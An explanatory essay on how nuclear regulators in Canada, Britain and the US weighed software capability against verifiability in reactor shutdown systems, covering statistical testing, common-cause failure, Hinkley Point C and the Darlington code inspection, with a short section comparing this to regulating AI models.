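# Trading capability for verifiability: nuclear digital safety systems and the regulation of AI

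## The choice a regulator faces when a safety system cannot be inspected

Every nuclear power reactor has a protection system, which detects dangerous conditions and triggers shutdown or emergency cooling. Engineers long built these systems from relays and analogue circuits. In the early 1980s they began to use computers, and regulators then had to license software that reactor safety depended on. Even if a utility had a reactor ready to run and a shutdown computer that had passed its tests, the regulator lacked the evidence to estimate how likely the computer was to fail when needed.

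Canada's regulator faced this problem in 1987 at the Darlington station, east of Toronto, where the utility had already written its shutdown software and tested it extensively. *Parnas Tables*, a set of slides by Bill Kelly, a retired engineer from the operator, lists the regulator's concerns, including "uncertain risk". According to Kelly, the underlying problem was that nobody had a way to quantify the software's reliability.

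### How a protection system works

A reactor's safety system has a narrow job. Sensors measure quantities such as neutron power, coolant flow and pressure, and logic shuts the reactor down, or trips it, if a reading crosses a limit called a setpoint. *Control and safety computers in CANDU power stations*, a 1985 article by Gilbert, a manager at the company that designed Canada's CANDU reactors, describes two independent shutdown systems per reactor. Each has three separate channels of sensors and logic, and the reactor trips only when at least two of the three signal a trip. Every channel also takes two different measurements for each accident the system is designed to handle, in case one kind of measurement misses it.

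The final steps of a shutdown are mechanical, and *Reactor Shutdown Systems*, a training lesson from the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes them relay by relay. While the reactor runs normally, current flows through the relays and through a magnetic clutch that holds neutron-absorbing rods out of the core. When a reading crosses its setpoint, a relay loses power and the contacts in its channel open. If only one channel is open, current still reaches the clutch by another path. If two are open, the clutch loses current and releases the rods, which fall into the core under gravity and stop the chain reaction. A loss of power has the same effect, which makes the design fail-safe. The second shutdown system has higher setpoints, so it acts as a backup if the first has not acted. It uses a different physical mechanism, in which pressurised helium forces a neutron-absorbing liquid into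 the reactor.

With a two-out-of-three vote, one faulty channel cannot shut the reactor down unnecessarily, and one dead channel cannot block a shutdown that the plant needs. Suppose each channel fails independently on one demand in a hundred. The system's probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that at least two channels fail together, is then 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about three in ten thousand. Gilbert gives the CANDU target as one failure in a thousand attempts, so three channels that are each much less reliable than the target would together meet it comfortably. This calculation depends entirely on the channels failing independently.

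### What software changed

Late in the design of the 600-megawatt CANDU reactor, safety analysis showed that some setpoints should vary with reactor power and with which of the main pumps were running. Gilbert and Martin explain in *The Application of Computers in 600 MWe CANDU Shutdown Systems* that the designers rejected commercial analogue instruments as too inflexible for this and chose a microcomputer. The varying setpoint is an example of capability, meaning what a system can do, including safety functions that a simpler system could not perform.

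The microcomputer could also check itself, whereas a stuck relay can go unnoticed until somebody tests it. It ran through its program every 35 milliseconds, using live readings on one pass and stored test data on the next. If a test pass gave a wrong answer, the program stopped resetting an external timer, which then tripped the channel.

*The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), by a British study group of software and nuclear specialists, describes further benefits. One is "calculated parameters", key characteristics of the plant that a computer continuously works out from its readings. Before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, staff in many control rooms used tables to calculate by hand how close the cooling water was to boiling. Computers can also send many signals down one cable, which reduces the wiring and therefore the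 risk of fire.

The drawback of digital logic is that its behaviour is discontinuous. A program that handles one input correctly may fail on a nearly identical one, whereas a bridge that has carried ten tonnes will normally carry nine. There are also far too many possible inputs to test them all. Changes to a program are risky for the same reason. Littlewood and colleagues recall a change to the software of US telephone switches that seemed too small to need testing, but contained a fault that brought down the Eastern seaboard's long-distance system for several hours.

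A large program is less verifiable than the relay circuit described above. Verification means producing evidence that a system does what it must and nothing unsafe, and verifiability is how far an outside assessor can obtain that evidence with an acceptable amount of time and money. An assessor can draw the relay circuit on one sheet of paper and work out what happens if any contact sticks. Nobody can do the same for a program of several thousand lines, because there is no obvious limit to the ways it might fail.

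Relays in three redundant channels tend to wear out at different times, but three copies of a program contain the same mistakes from the start, so one unusual plant condition can trigger the same mistake in every channel at once. When redundant channels fail together for one shared reason, it is called a common-cause failure. *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2021), review guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), warns that the design errors behind such failures can survive rigorous development, verification and testing. These errors can also activate equipment when nothing is wrong.

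If a shared fault defeats all three channels on one demand in two hundred, the whole system fails at least that often, which is five times the CANDU target. Adding more identical channels would not help, because they would have the same fault.

Relays and pipes have design faults too. Littlewood and colleagues cite a study of failures and accidents in industrial pipework and vessels that attributed 23 percent of the accidents to design, and they wonder how well engineers have justified their claims of independence for older, non-software equipment. Some people in the British nuclear industry believed they did not need to worry about design faults in a simple, hard-wired system. The study group thought this view deserved consideration, and design faults are easier to find in a simple circuit, but the view goes too far.

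### "Unsafe" and "not shown to be safe"

A regulator can withhold a licence because the evidence does not show that a system is safe, without claiming that the system will fail too often. The system might even run for forty years without a fault. Brian Wichmann, acting chairman of a British group on safety-critical software, made this distinction in comments to The Independent about the computer for the Sizewell B reactor. He said the builder had "undoubtedly" done a good job, but that relying on 100,000 lines of code was "unsatisfactory".

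The burden of proof falls on the operator. In a written answer to the UK Parliament in October 1991 (Hansard, *Sizewell B*), a minister said that the nuclear inspectorate would not consent to the use of the software until the operator had made an acceptable safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

Littlewood and colleagues found that the computer-based systems in Canada, France and the UK had tended to perform satisfactorily once in operation, despite the disputes over licensing them. The hard part had been demonstrating beforehand that they would. The same study group warned that the operating record was far too short to prove any of the systems free of a catastrophic fault. A good record is therefore weak evidence that the regulators were wrong to hesitate, and in any case they had to decide before the systems had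 an operating record.

### The options, and who pays for them

Between a plain yes and a plain no lie several restrictions, limits that a regulator imposes because verification is incomplete.

| Decision | What happens to the shutdown computer | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | It enters service as designed | People near the plant, who bear the risk if the doubts prove right |
| Delay | It waits while the utility gathers more evidence | The utility, in interest and lost output, and perhaps its customers |
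| Freeze | It runs, but nobody may change it without a new review | The operator, who forgoes improvements and may have to live with known faults |
| Narrow | It performs fewer functions | The designer, who must provide the others some other way, or the plant, which goes without them |
| Cap the claim | It runs, but the safety case may credit it with only a limited reliability | The designer, who must find the missing protection elsewhere |
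| Require a backup | It runs alongside a second system of a different kind | The utility, which builds, tests and maintains both |
| Refuse | It never enters service | The supplier, and anyone whose safety the computer would have improved |

Kelly put the interest on Darlington's construction cost at about $1.8 million a day, which gave the utility a strong reason to do whatever would get the licence soonest. The costs of a freeze build up over time, which makes it look cheaper at first. Lawford and Wassyng (2012), in *Formal Verification of Nuclear Systems*, observe that without mathematical proof methods, even a fairly minor change to shutdown software brings another extensive and expensive round of testing and review. To avoid that expense, an operator may well leave an imperfect program alone.

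Designers sometimes restrict a system before anyone orders them to. In the 600-megawatt CANDU, microcomputers handled six of the nine trip measurements, and analogue equipment kept the other three. The designers also divided the six between two computers in each channel, so that one failure would not disable all six in that channel. One computer might have been enough, but Gilbert and Martin report that the designers expected two to be easier to license.

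A backup is worth having only if it keeps working when a fault disables the computer. It therefore has to differ from the computer, and engineers call this difference diversity. Sizewell B achieved it with a non-computerised secondary system behind the computerised primary one, as a minister had told Parliament (Hansard, 1989).

Each of these decisions leaves some residual risk. Where the regulator has delayed or refused a replacement, this includes the risk of the older equipment that stays in service. That equipment fails too. In the CANDU shutdown systems, up to 1991, about one in four failures among the conventional parts was potentially unsafe, while every computer failure was safe. Older equipment can also stay in service for a long time. World Nuclear News' *US NRC approves Limerick digital retrofit project* dates the two reactors at Limerick, in Pennsylvania, to 1986 and 1990, and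 they still had analogue safety controls at the start of 2026.

A new reactor has no old safety system to keep, so the fair comparison is with the relay-based design the utility could have built, or with the coal and gas plants that may have to run while the reactor stands idle.

A regulator can usually estimate the risk from old equipment using years of failure records. For the new computer, the regulator may have good engineering reasons to expect a lower risk but no trustworthy estimate of it. A regulator who keeps the old equipment because its risk can be measured may therefore be accepting the larger risk, but approving the computer means trusting that its channels do not all share a hidden fault.

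### From the first trip computers to Limerick

Regulators have faced this decision for more than four decades. *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures* (Dorman, 2022), a paper from the NRC's staff to its commissioners, traces concern about common-cause failure to the mid-1960s. In the 1970s, the NRC began receiving applications that included digital technology in protection systems.

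CANDU trip computers entered service in July 1982. That year Ontario Hydro, the utility behind the Darlington station, decided to put all of Darlington's shutdown logic on computers. The regulator agreed, although Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston (1994) note in *Case study* that there were open questions about how to develop and license such a system. Darlington received its first licence in 1990, with further work on the software still to come.

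The NRC settled its own policy in 1993. If a common-cause failure could disable a safety function, the plant had to have a different means of protection that was unlikely to suffer the same failure. By 2022 the staff wanted more flexibility, but Dorman concedes that there was still too little experience to quantify the probability of such failures with confidence. In January 2026 the NRC (2026) allowed Limerick to replace several analogue safety systems with a single digital one, the first such approval for an operating US plant. Much of the American fleet still relies on analogue controls.

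### Why AI models raise the same choice

A large language model is also software with discontinuous behaviour, and its developer cannot test it on every input. Developers run many identical copies, so one defect can appear in all of them. Reading the program, as inspectors eventually did at Darlington, helps much less, because a model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers set by training, and nobody has written a specification of the right answer to every request. A shutdown system is an easier case because it deals with a limited set of dangerous conditions and has one safe response to them. Littlewood and colleagues judged that systems with no safe state, such as flight controls and software that assists operators, can be much harder to analyse. Still, a model may do a job better than the arrangement it would replace, and a regulator who holds it back keeps that arrangement in use,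 with its own failures. Nuclear regulators already face this question in their own industry. The UK government's *10th CNS UK national report*, prepared under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, proposes a regulatory sandbox for AI, a setting for supervised trials, as a good practice for other countries.

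## Set the reliability target and work out what testing can show

A regulator cannot judge whether a shutdown computer has passed enough tests until someone decides how often it is allowed to fail. That target comes from the plant's risk analysis, which estimates how often each kind of fault will occur and what would happen if the protection system did not act.

### From accidents to a target

A plant fault becomes an unprotected accident only if the protection system also fails. Analysts therefore estimate the yearly frequency of such accidents by multiplying the yearly frequency of the fault by the system's probability of failure on demand. To set a target for that probability, they divide the highest accident frequency they will accept by the frequency of the fault. If a fault that requires a shutdown occurs about once a year, and the designers want it to go unprotected no more than once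 in ten million years, the protection system may fail on at most one demand in ten million. If the fault occurred only once in ten years, the limit would be one in a million.

The overall requirement at Sizewell B was one failure in ten million demands. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), gives a typical split of one failure in a thousand demands for the computerised primary system and one in ten thousand for the simple hardware system that backs it up. Multiplying the two figures to get one in ten million is valid only if the systems fail independently.

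An operator can relax the protection system's reliability target on paper by claiming more reliability for the rest of the plant. If the analysis credits each of three minor control systems with catching nine faults in ten, the calculated number of demands on the protection system falls a thousandfold, so that system can be a thousand times less reliable. ONR warns its inspectors about this because the minor systems may share software faults. It expects operators to claim no better than about one failure in ten for the minor systems combined. The analysis also has to count the times a computer acts unnecessarily, since this can itself start an accident.

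ONR's starting figure for the most important class of computer system is one failure in ten thousand demands, which is also the best it will normally accept for any single computer. The next two classes start at one in a hundred and one in ten. If an operator doesn't provide a robust justification, ONR generally limits the claim to about three failures in ten demands.

### Why a deterministic program has a probability of failure

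Unlike a relay, which may stick one day and work the next, a program that starts in the same state and receives the same inputs gives the same answer every time, so it seems odd to speak of its chance of failing. One of the international standards that ONR uses calls software reliability "usually a qualitative measure", and ONR wants the case for a program to rest mainly on how its makers built and checked it, with statistics in support.

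A program can have a probability of failure even though nothing inside it is random, because the demands on it are random. Nobody knows what combination of pressures, flows and timings the next plant fault will bring. If the program mishandles a set of combinations that together make up one demand in 5,000, its probability of failure on demand is one in 5,000. That figure applies only to a particular plant, since the same program would fail more often in a reactor where those combinations were more common. Testers therefore need the operational profile, meaning the range of situations a system will meet in use and how often each occurs.

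### Counting the tests

If a program fails on a fraction p of demands, it passes one randomly chosen test with probability 1 − p, and it passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 0.001, the chance of 4,600 straight passes is about 1 percent. A tester who sees 4,600 straight passes can conclude that either p is below 0.001 or the program had at most about a 1 percent chance of passing them all.

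To support a target p with confidence C, the tester needs enough passes to make

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C, or n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

For small p and 99 percent confidence, n is roughly 4.6 divided by p, so a target ten times stricter requires ten times as many tests. The last column below assumes that each test takes five minutes, including resetting the equipment.

| Target: one failure in | Passes needed, 50% confidence | Passes needed, 99% confidence | Time at 99% |
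|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 demands | 690 | 4,600 | 16 days |
| 10,000 demands | 6,900 | 46,000 | 160 days |
| 100,000 demands | 69,000 | 460,000 | 4.4 years |

The middle row matches the rounded figures in ONR's guide, 46,000 and 7,000 tests. ONR wants 95 to 99 percent confidence when an operator is justifying a safety system, but it accepts 50 percent for the best estimates used in a risk model. A program that only just misses the target would pass the 7,000-test series about half the time.

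Ninety-nine percent confidence means that a program whose failure rate is at or above the limit would have had at most a 1 percent chance of passing. It does not mean that a program that passed has a 99 percent chance of meeting its target. The rule can also reject good programs. A program that fails once in 100,000 demands is ten times better than a target of one in 10,000, but it still has a 37 percent chance of failing at least once in 46,000 tests.

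### How the count can mislead

The arithmetic is sound only if the tests resemble real demands and occur in the same proportions. Suppose the testers leave out a rare kind of transient that accounts for one demand in 500, and the program always fails on it. The true failure probability is then at least one in 500, twenty times a target of one in 10,000. The program could still pass 46,000 tests, and more tests with the same omission would not reveal the failure. Engineers can reduce this risk by deriving the mix of test demands from the physics of the plant.

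Testers also have to check whether each answer was right. They automate this with a second program, called an oracle, which ONR cautions can be a challenge to build. An oracle that misses half of all failures at random doubles the lowest failure probability that the tests can rule out. The effect is worse if the oracle and the program are based on the same misreading of the specification, because every wrong answer the misreading causes then counts as a pass.

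Each test must also start from the same state, so that earlier tests cannot affect it. EDF and AREVA, the French companies behind the reactor design for Hinkley Point C in Somerset, say in their *Resolution Plan for GI-UKEPR-CI-02* (2011) that digital filters make this difficult. A filter uses earlier readings to smooth a noisy signal, so testers have to wait for it to settle. Resetting also means that a series of five-minute tests will never reveal a fault that appears only after a month of continuous running. ONR therefore encourages designers of safety systems to make a program's calculations depend on only a short history. A designer who follows that advice may give up some useful signal processing so that others can test the program.

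The test rig's equipment should also match the plant's, but a full copy is expensive. *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system* (Tooley and Stokes, 1992) describes a rig for Sizewell B that was connected to a representative set of the equipment. According to EDF and AREVA, the testers there also had to alter some time delays to finish the tests in a reasonable time. For Hinkley Point C, the companies proposed to test one of the protection system's four divisions on real hardware and simulate the other three. The testers would then have to show that the simulated divisions behave like real ones.

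The evidence also applies only to the version tested so, strictly speaking, even a small correction resets the count to zero. This is awkward for a plant under construction. In CORYS's *Hinkley Point nearing a milestone in verification and validation of safety I&C*, an engineer at the contractor said that the control specifications were "subject to change right up until reactor start-up".

### One failure, and what the assessor believed beforehand

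If a test fails, the original claim no longer holds. Planning from the start to allow one failure would have required about 66,000 tests instead of 46,000 for the same target and confidence. Allowing for a failure makes sense with a component that wears out, but a software failure exposes a specific fault that will recur whenever similar inputs do. ONR expects the operator to correct the fault and retest the new version. If independent checks, including testing, find a significant number of faults, ONR wants the developer to go back through the production process and look for similar errors elsewhere.

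The rule so far leaves out what an assessor already knows about the program. A Bayesian assessor states that knowledge as a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible values of p, and updates it as results come in. An assessor who starts with no opinion, treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely, needs just one test fewer than the rule requires.

An informative prior can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose an assessor thinks a program is either good, failing once in 100,000 demands, or bad, failing once in 1,000. If she considers the two equally likely, about 4,600 passes make her 99 percent sure that it is good. If a review of the design has already convinced her that good is nine times as likely as bad, about 2,400 passes are enough. But 2,400 passes are poor evidence against a program that fails once in 10,000 demands, a possibility she excluded before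 testing. Such a program would pass them all nearly four times in five. The reduction in testing is only as trustworthy as the review behind the prior, so a regulator has to examine the review as closely as the tests.

### How far testing can go

Two papers from 1993 describe the limits of testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered systems such as flight controls, for which the target may be one failure in a billion hours. To show with 99 percent confidence that a system meets that target, the rule above requires 4.6 billion hours of testing without a failure. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take more than 500 years. Butler and Finelli argued that writing several versions of the program does not avoid the problem, because engineers would have to assume that the versions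 fail independently, which they cannot check at such low failure rates.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If an assessor starts from near-ignorance and a system then runs without failure for some period, the chance that it will run without failure for another period of the same length is only about half. They thought other evidence, such as a good development process or a record of similar products, helps, but not by the several orders of magnitude required. They accepted that a system might be that reliable, but argued that nobody could demonstrate it in advance.

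Testing can establish software reliability in some cases, although these papers are sometimes taken to show that it never can. A shutdown system acts rarely, and its target is far less demanding than an aircraft's. Demonstrating one failure in ten thousand demands takes 46,000 tests, which last months, and that is feasible for a utility that spends years building a reactor. Testing becomes impractical if a single computer has to meet the whole requirement of one failure in ten million demands, which would take 46 million tests, or about 440 years at five minutes each. Littlewood and colleagues concluded in 1998 that the reliability anyone can demonstrate for software is "quite modest", and that a safety case should not depend on more.

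University of Bristol's *Statistical testing validates new protection software for nuclear power stations*, the university's own account of the research and its influence, describes a model by John May and Luping Chen that estimates reliability by running the software on simulated hardware. Testers could then run many copies at once and start before the real equipment exists. The university says this can break the published limits on what testing can demonstrate. It would save time, but the testers would have to show that the simulator reproduces the hardware's faults as well as its normal behaviour. They would also need a profile accurate enough for the target, which faster testing does not provide. If the target is one failure in ten million demands, omitting a single kind of event that makes up one demand in a million could invalidate the claim.

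The more common reply is to combine testing with other evidence. An ONR research report concluded that no single method is enough to estimate software reliability accurately. ONR's procedure has two parts, and ONR expects both to be sound. The developer shows "production excellence", meaning good practice from specification to final system, and a separate team examines the finished product, for instance by analysing its code and running statistical tests. Combining methods is sensible because a code review can find a fault in a situation the test profile left out, and a test can expose a timing problem that reviewers missed. The combined evidence does not yield an exact number, and ONR leaves the inspector to judge whether it justifies the claimed figure.

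### From Bristol to the regulator's guidance

Researchers had to show that statistical testing was useful before the nuclear industry would pay for it. Between 2001 and 2004, Silke Kuball, May and Gordon Hughes at the University of Bristol showed how one set of tests could serve both a reliability target and the more familiar aim of exercising as much of the code as possible. In a trial on turret-control software, the method found every fault that standard testing had found, and some new ones. The university says this persuaded engineers in the industry and at the regulator. An industry body whose members include Britain's nuclear licensees funded much of the research.

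In its safety principles, ONR now describes statistical testing as "highly recommended" for demonstrating the numerical reliability of computer-based safety systems. The university quotes a senior ONR inspector who described the Bristol research as "a major factor" in the decision to recommend it. The university was arguing for the importance of its own work, but ONR's guidance does cite May and Chen's research on failures in redundant channels.

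EDF Energy (2024) classes the method as black-box testing, which examines how a device responds without looking at its code. It therefore suits buyers of "smart" instruments, such as temperature transmitters with small built-in programs, whose makers often keep the code secret. May and Kuball worked out how to test such devices statistically. EDF and AREVA's *PCSR* (2012), the safety report for the British version of their reactor, allows statistical tests to replace a code review for a device in the middle safety class if the maker refuses access and no suitable alternative exists. Testing is less useful for equipment that works continuously, because there are no separate demands to count. The *PCSR* excludes the protection system's operator display for that reason.

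### The 50,000 tests at Hinkley Point C

The regulator, ONR, disagreed with the designers, EDF and AREVA, over how much testing Hinkley Point C's protection system needed. According to ONR's *Protection System Independent Confidence Building Measures*, the companies offered in 2011 to run 5,000 tests on the real equipment and suggested investigating another 50,000 on a simulator as research. ONR expected 50,000 tests. If all 5,000 tests had passed, the companies could have claimed with 99 percent confidence only that the system would fail no more than about once in 1,100 demands. They would have had 39 percent confidence that it met the target of one failure in 10,000 demands.

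ONR asked the companies to work out how many tests were "reasonably practicable" instead of simply imposing its own figure. This standard in British safety law weighs the cost, time and trouble of a precaution against the risk it removes. The companies began estimating how long a typical test would take, how long the rig would take to build, and when operator training would need the same equipment. By November 2012 EDF and AREVA were proposing 50,000 tests on the final software, which would take about 174 days of continuous running at five minutes each. For a control system with a target of one failure in a hundred demands, they planned only 500 tests, slightly more than the 460 that the rule requires. Analysing all of that system's software would have taken "many tens of man years", which they did not consider reasonable for such a modest target.

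The plan was ready long before the software. In November 2021, ONR's *Inspection of factory acceptance testing of the protection system* (2021) found that the operator had cut testing of the first version back to "debugging" and would make no safety claim on it. Some procedures were unsigned and some records were incomplete, which mattered because the results would still shape the next version. In May 2023 ONR (2023) accepted that the project had learned the lessons. By March 2024 functional testing of version 2, effectively the version for delivery to site, was under way in Erlangen, Germany, and ONR found the arrangements appropriate. Functional tests check each required function against its specification. They do not count towards the 50,000 because they are not drawn at random from an operational profile.

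ONR's *Hinkley Point C* (2026) reports that when inspectors visited in November 2025, the site was installing and commissioning its first control cabinets, which serve the non-nuclear part of the plant and the electrical supply. There appears to be no public report of whether the 50,000 tests on the protection system have begun, or of their results. ONR wants these tests to follow the factory tests and to use the final software, so if the software changes late, the operator must either repeat months of work or rely on tests of an older version. EDF and AREVA anticipated this in 2011, when they planned to develop a qualitative argument for running fewer statistical tests on later versions.

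## Inspect the finished software line by line: Darlington

Statistical tests show how often a program gives the right answer, but not how it arrives at that answer. The Canadian regulator wanted to know both at Darlington, so it made the operator compare the finished shutdown software with its requirements, one subprogram at a time, before the first reactor could run at full power.

Each of the station's four reactors has the two independent shutdown systems usual in a CANDU plant. The logic for the first, which drops the rods, took about 7,000 lines of FORTRAN, and the logic for the second, which injects the liquid, took about 13,000 lines of Pascal. Another 6,000 lines, divided between them, were in assembler, a language close to the machine's own instructions. The two systems ran on different makes of computer. Each was allowed to be unavailable for no more than a thousandth of the time,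 or about nine hours a year.

### From agreement in principle to deadlock

*An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston, 1993) contains the fullest record of the dispute. Two interviewers questioned both sides in 1992 and collected a chronology from each. The regulator, then called the Atomic Energy Control Board, helped fund the survey.

When the regulator accepted computerised shutdown in principle in June 1982, it asked Ontario Hydro to keep the system as simple as past designs. The regulator said that Ontario Hydro and AECL, the state-owned company that designed the reactors, committed themselves before finishing their own feasibility study. In 1985 auditors found that the developers had departed from their software plan in places, and the regulator complained that coding had begun before anyone issued the specification. By the end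 of 1986 the regulator's staff were convinced there was a serious problem but unsure what it was.

In mid-1987 they hired David Parnas, a software researcher at Queen's University in Ontario. He reported serious design deficiencies. He mainly objected that the documentation was too poor for anyone to review the software and establish whether it was adequate. He recommended rewriting the software using information hiding, in which each module conceals one design decision that is likely to change, so that changing it later affects only that module.

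Ontario Hydro and AECL refused. They had modelled the program on the relay-based shutdown system at an older station, the program had a good test history, and they knew of no safety problem in it. They also worried that a rewrite could introduce new mistakes, which was reasonable because years of test results would not have carried over to a new program. In December 1987 they held a meeting to explain to Parnas his "misconceptions" about the design.

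The regulator sought other opinions. Harlan Mills, another software researcher, confirmed Parnas's findings, and nuclear software experts in the United States, Britain, France and Germany all advised that there might be a serious problem. In November 1988 Ontario Hydro's internal review concluded that the software fell short of its designers' original standards. The revised code that arrived over the next two months contained only minor changes. Ontario Hydro then hired Nancy Leveson, a software safety specialist at the University of California, Irvine. She thought the code was reviewable and recommended a safety analysis and some changes, although the regulator's chronology describes her findings as basically similar to the regulator's own.

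By January 1989, every option was slow. A full redesign would have delayed the station, and procuring the equipment to return to relays would alone have taken about a year. Parnas proposed inspecting the existing code, and the two sides agreed on a procedure in May.

### Why the usual defences did not reassure the regulator

Kurt Asmis, a retired director of engineering safety evaluation at the regulator, later explained its reasoning in *Inspection of Safety Critical Software*. In 1987 his staff had a list of possible accidents and knew which ones depended on a prompt shutdown, but they did not know how software fails, how often it fails, or whether their usual defences would make failure less likely.

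One such defence is a margin of strength, which software cannot have because its behaviour is discontinuous. Another is spare capacity, which in software means extra error checks, but these add code that somebody has to analyse and test. Asmis also doubted that separately written programs would fail independently, because developers working apart tend to make related mistakes.

He did not conclude that the regulator should keep computers out. His staff were unwilling to give up software's safety advantages and saw a risk in relying on declining analogue technology. They therefore asked for the kind of evidence they already expected from other engineers. A structural engineer has to show by calculation that a containment building can bear the load of an accident, not just that the design resembles earlier ones that worked. Asmis's staff thought software could meet a similar standard because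 a sequence of program statements defines a mathematical function that turns one set of values into another.

### Three teams and a walkthrough

A team under Dominic Chan of AECL rewrote the requirements, which had been a mixture of English and informal code, as mathematical tables that gave the required output for every combination of conditions. The notation came from work on a US Navy aircraft. No more than three people wrote the new document, and Chan thought the added clarity was worth the effort.

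A second team, under Rick Hohendorf of Ontario Hydro, worked backwards from the code. For each subprogram it produced a program function table, which shows the outputs directly in terms of the inputs. Programmers usually calculate a result in several steps and store intermediate values. The tables leave out those values, so a reader can see what the subprogram does without tracing the steps.

Glenn Archinoff, also of Ontario Hydro, led the comparison. As Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum (2011) explain in *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry*, his analysts were completely independent of the people who had written the code tables. They matched each quantity in the requirements to a variable in the program and tried to prove that the two tables gave the same outputs. Wherever the tables differed mathematically, the analysts had to work out whether the shutdown system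 would behave differently.

The teams then presented their results to the regulator in a walkthrough moderated by an independent consultant. Richard Taylor, who reviewed the work for the regulator, checked the proofs and wrote many of his own. When his result differed from Ontario Hydro's, he asked why.

The teams did nearly all of this by hand, using Microsoft Excel to lay out the tables. Kelly, who took part, describes a subroutine that averages power readings. It had 34 executable lines, and its tables would have filled about 21 pages. Kelly worked 60 to 70 hours a week for a year. Ontario Hydro hired another analyst, Alan Wassyng, for six weeks but kept him for nearly ten months.

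### A disagreement at the boundary

An invented example shows how the comparison works. Suppose the requirement is: "Trip when coolant pressure reaches 10.0 megapascals, or 9.5 if any pump has stopped." The programmer sets a limit of 10.0 and lowers it to 9.5 if a pump has stopped. The program then subtracts the measured pressure from the limit to get a margin, and trips if the margin is less than zero. Once the analysts have eliminated the limit and the margin, they can set the two tables side by side:

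| Pumps | Pressure (megapascals) | Requirement | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| All running | Below 10.0 | No trip | No trip |
| All running | Exactly 10.0 | Trip | **No trip** |
| All running | Above 10.0 | Trip | Trip |
| Any stopped | Below 9.5 | No trip | No trip |
| Any stopped | Exactly 9.5 | Trip | **No trip** |
| Any stopped | Above 9.5 | Trip | Trip |

At exactly 10.0 the margin is zero, which is not less than zero, so the code does nothing. A reader could easily miss this in the program, where the limit and the comparison may be pages apart.

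The format also exposes gaps in the requirements. According to Lawford and Wassyng, the rows of a proper table must cover every possible input, and no two rows may overlap. If Chan's team had written rows only for "below 10.0" and "above 10.0", checking that the rows covered every input would have revealed the missing case, exactly 10.0, before anyone looked at the code.

Such a mismatch does not always affect safety. If the sensor divides a range of 0 to 20 megapascals into 4,096 steps, each step is about 0.005 megapascals. Tripping the reactor one step late is almost certainly harmless, and a tester who allowed a normal tolerance would have passed the code. But if the rule is to trip when two pumps have stopped, and the programmer makes the same slip by testing for more than two, the reactor keeps running with two pumps stopped. The two mistakes look alike in a table, so somebody who understands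 the reactor has to judge each one. At Darlington, Ontario Hydro's safety division did this, and the programmers changed the code only where safety was at stake.

### What the inspection found and what it left out

According to Parnas, the inspection found one major error that earlier tests and reviews had missed. An ambiguity in the documentation had caused the error, which the programmers corrected. Parnas's lecture slides *Document Driven Testing and Inspection* (2005) also report 218 discrepancies found at a nuclear plant after six years of careful testing. The slides do not name the plant, but the details fit Darlington. The figure includes every mismatch, however trivial, not just dangerous faults.

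The participants disagreed about whether any of the discrepancies affected safety. Ontario Hydro and AECL told the interviewers that nobody had discovered a safety-related problem. Craigen and colleagues concluded that safety was an issue in a few instances and that the programmers had modified the code. The two sides may have meant different things by "safety-related", since a correction can make a program more robust even if the original flaw would never have prevented a shutdown. Leveson's analysis, which worked backwards from dangerous outcomes to the code that could cause them, found no error that could create a hazard. It still led to 42 changes, and she said Ontario Hydro considered the system safer as a result.

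Kelly complains that the process was extremely strict about the code but ignored "real issues": the compiler, the kernel, timing and arithmetic. The compiler translates a program into machine instructions. If it mistranslates a line, the tables describe a program that the computer is not running. Asmis says his staff deliberately left compilers out because these tools had proved reliable in service and tests of the finished system would run the compiled code. That is sensible, but it made the proof depend partly on the kind of testing it was supposed to supplement.

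The kernel is the small program that handled the clock and fatal errors in the second shutdown system. The first shutdown system had no operating system. Hohendorf acknowledged that the kernel caused his team difficulties. A function table gives the right output but does not show whether the computer produces it soon enough, and these programs had to complete a full cycle in about 50 or 65 milliseconds. Kelly overstates his case on timing, since analysts separately studied processes that ran out of step with each other, and Hohendorf said that writing the tables had revealed some timing problems. His point about arithmetic is stronger, because a table can treat numbers as exact while the computer rounds them.

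The comparison also took the requirements as given. If the safety analysts had chosen the wrong pressure limit, a program that applied it perfectly would still have passed. Kelly had this in mind when he said the exercise focused on meeting requirements and neglected objectives.

As a result of the inspection, AECL also finally agreed to remove the original program's extra self-checking code, a safety feature that Parnas considered meaningless and Leveson wanted to reduce. Self-checking was one of the advantages computers had over relays, so the removal traded a little capability for verifiability. None of the accounts includes an estimate of how many hardware faults the deleted checks might have caught.

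### How long it held up the licence, and at what cost

The regulator named the software as a possible obstacle to licensing in March 1987 and issued the full-power licence in February 1990. The delay to the station was much shorter than those three years, because the reactors were not ready to run for most of that time. Craigen and colleagues estimate that the delay was at least two or three months, and perhaps as long as a year.

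The dates are consistent with the lower figure. Inspection of the first shutdown system began in August 1989, and the regulator allowed the reactor to run at low power in November. Full power followed about three months later, once the teams had inspected the second system. A year's delay would mean everything else was ready by early 1989. Parnas recalled that vibration and bearing problems had also delayed the station, so software did not cause the whole delay.

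Kelly and Craigen and colleagues give very different figures for the cost, all in Canadian dollars:

| | Kelly | Craigen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the inspection | At least $18 million | About $4 million |
| Work involved | About 187,000 hours | 35 person-years |
| Interest on the station | $1.8 million a day | $20 million a month |
| Inspection cost as days of interest | 10 | 6 |

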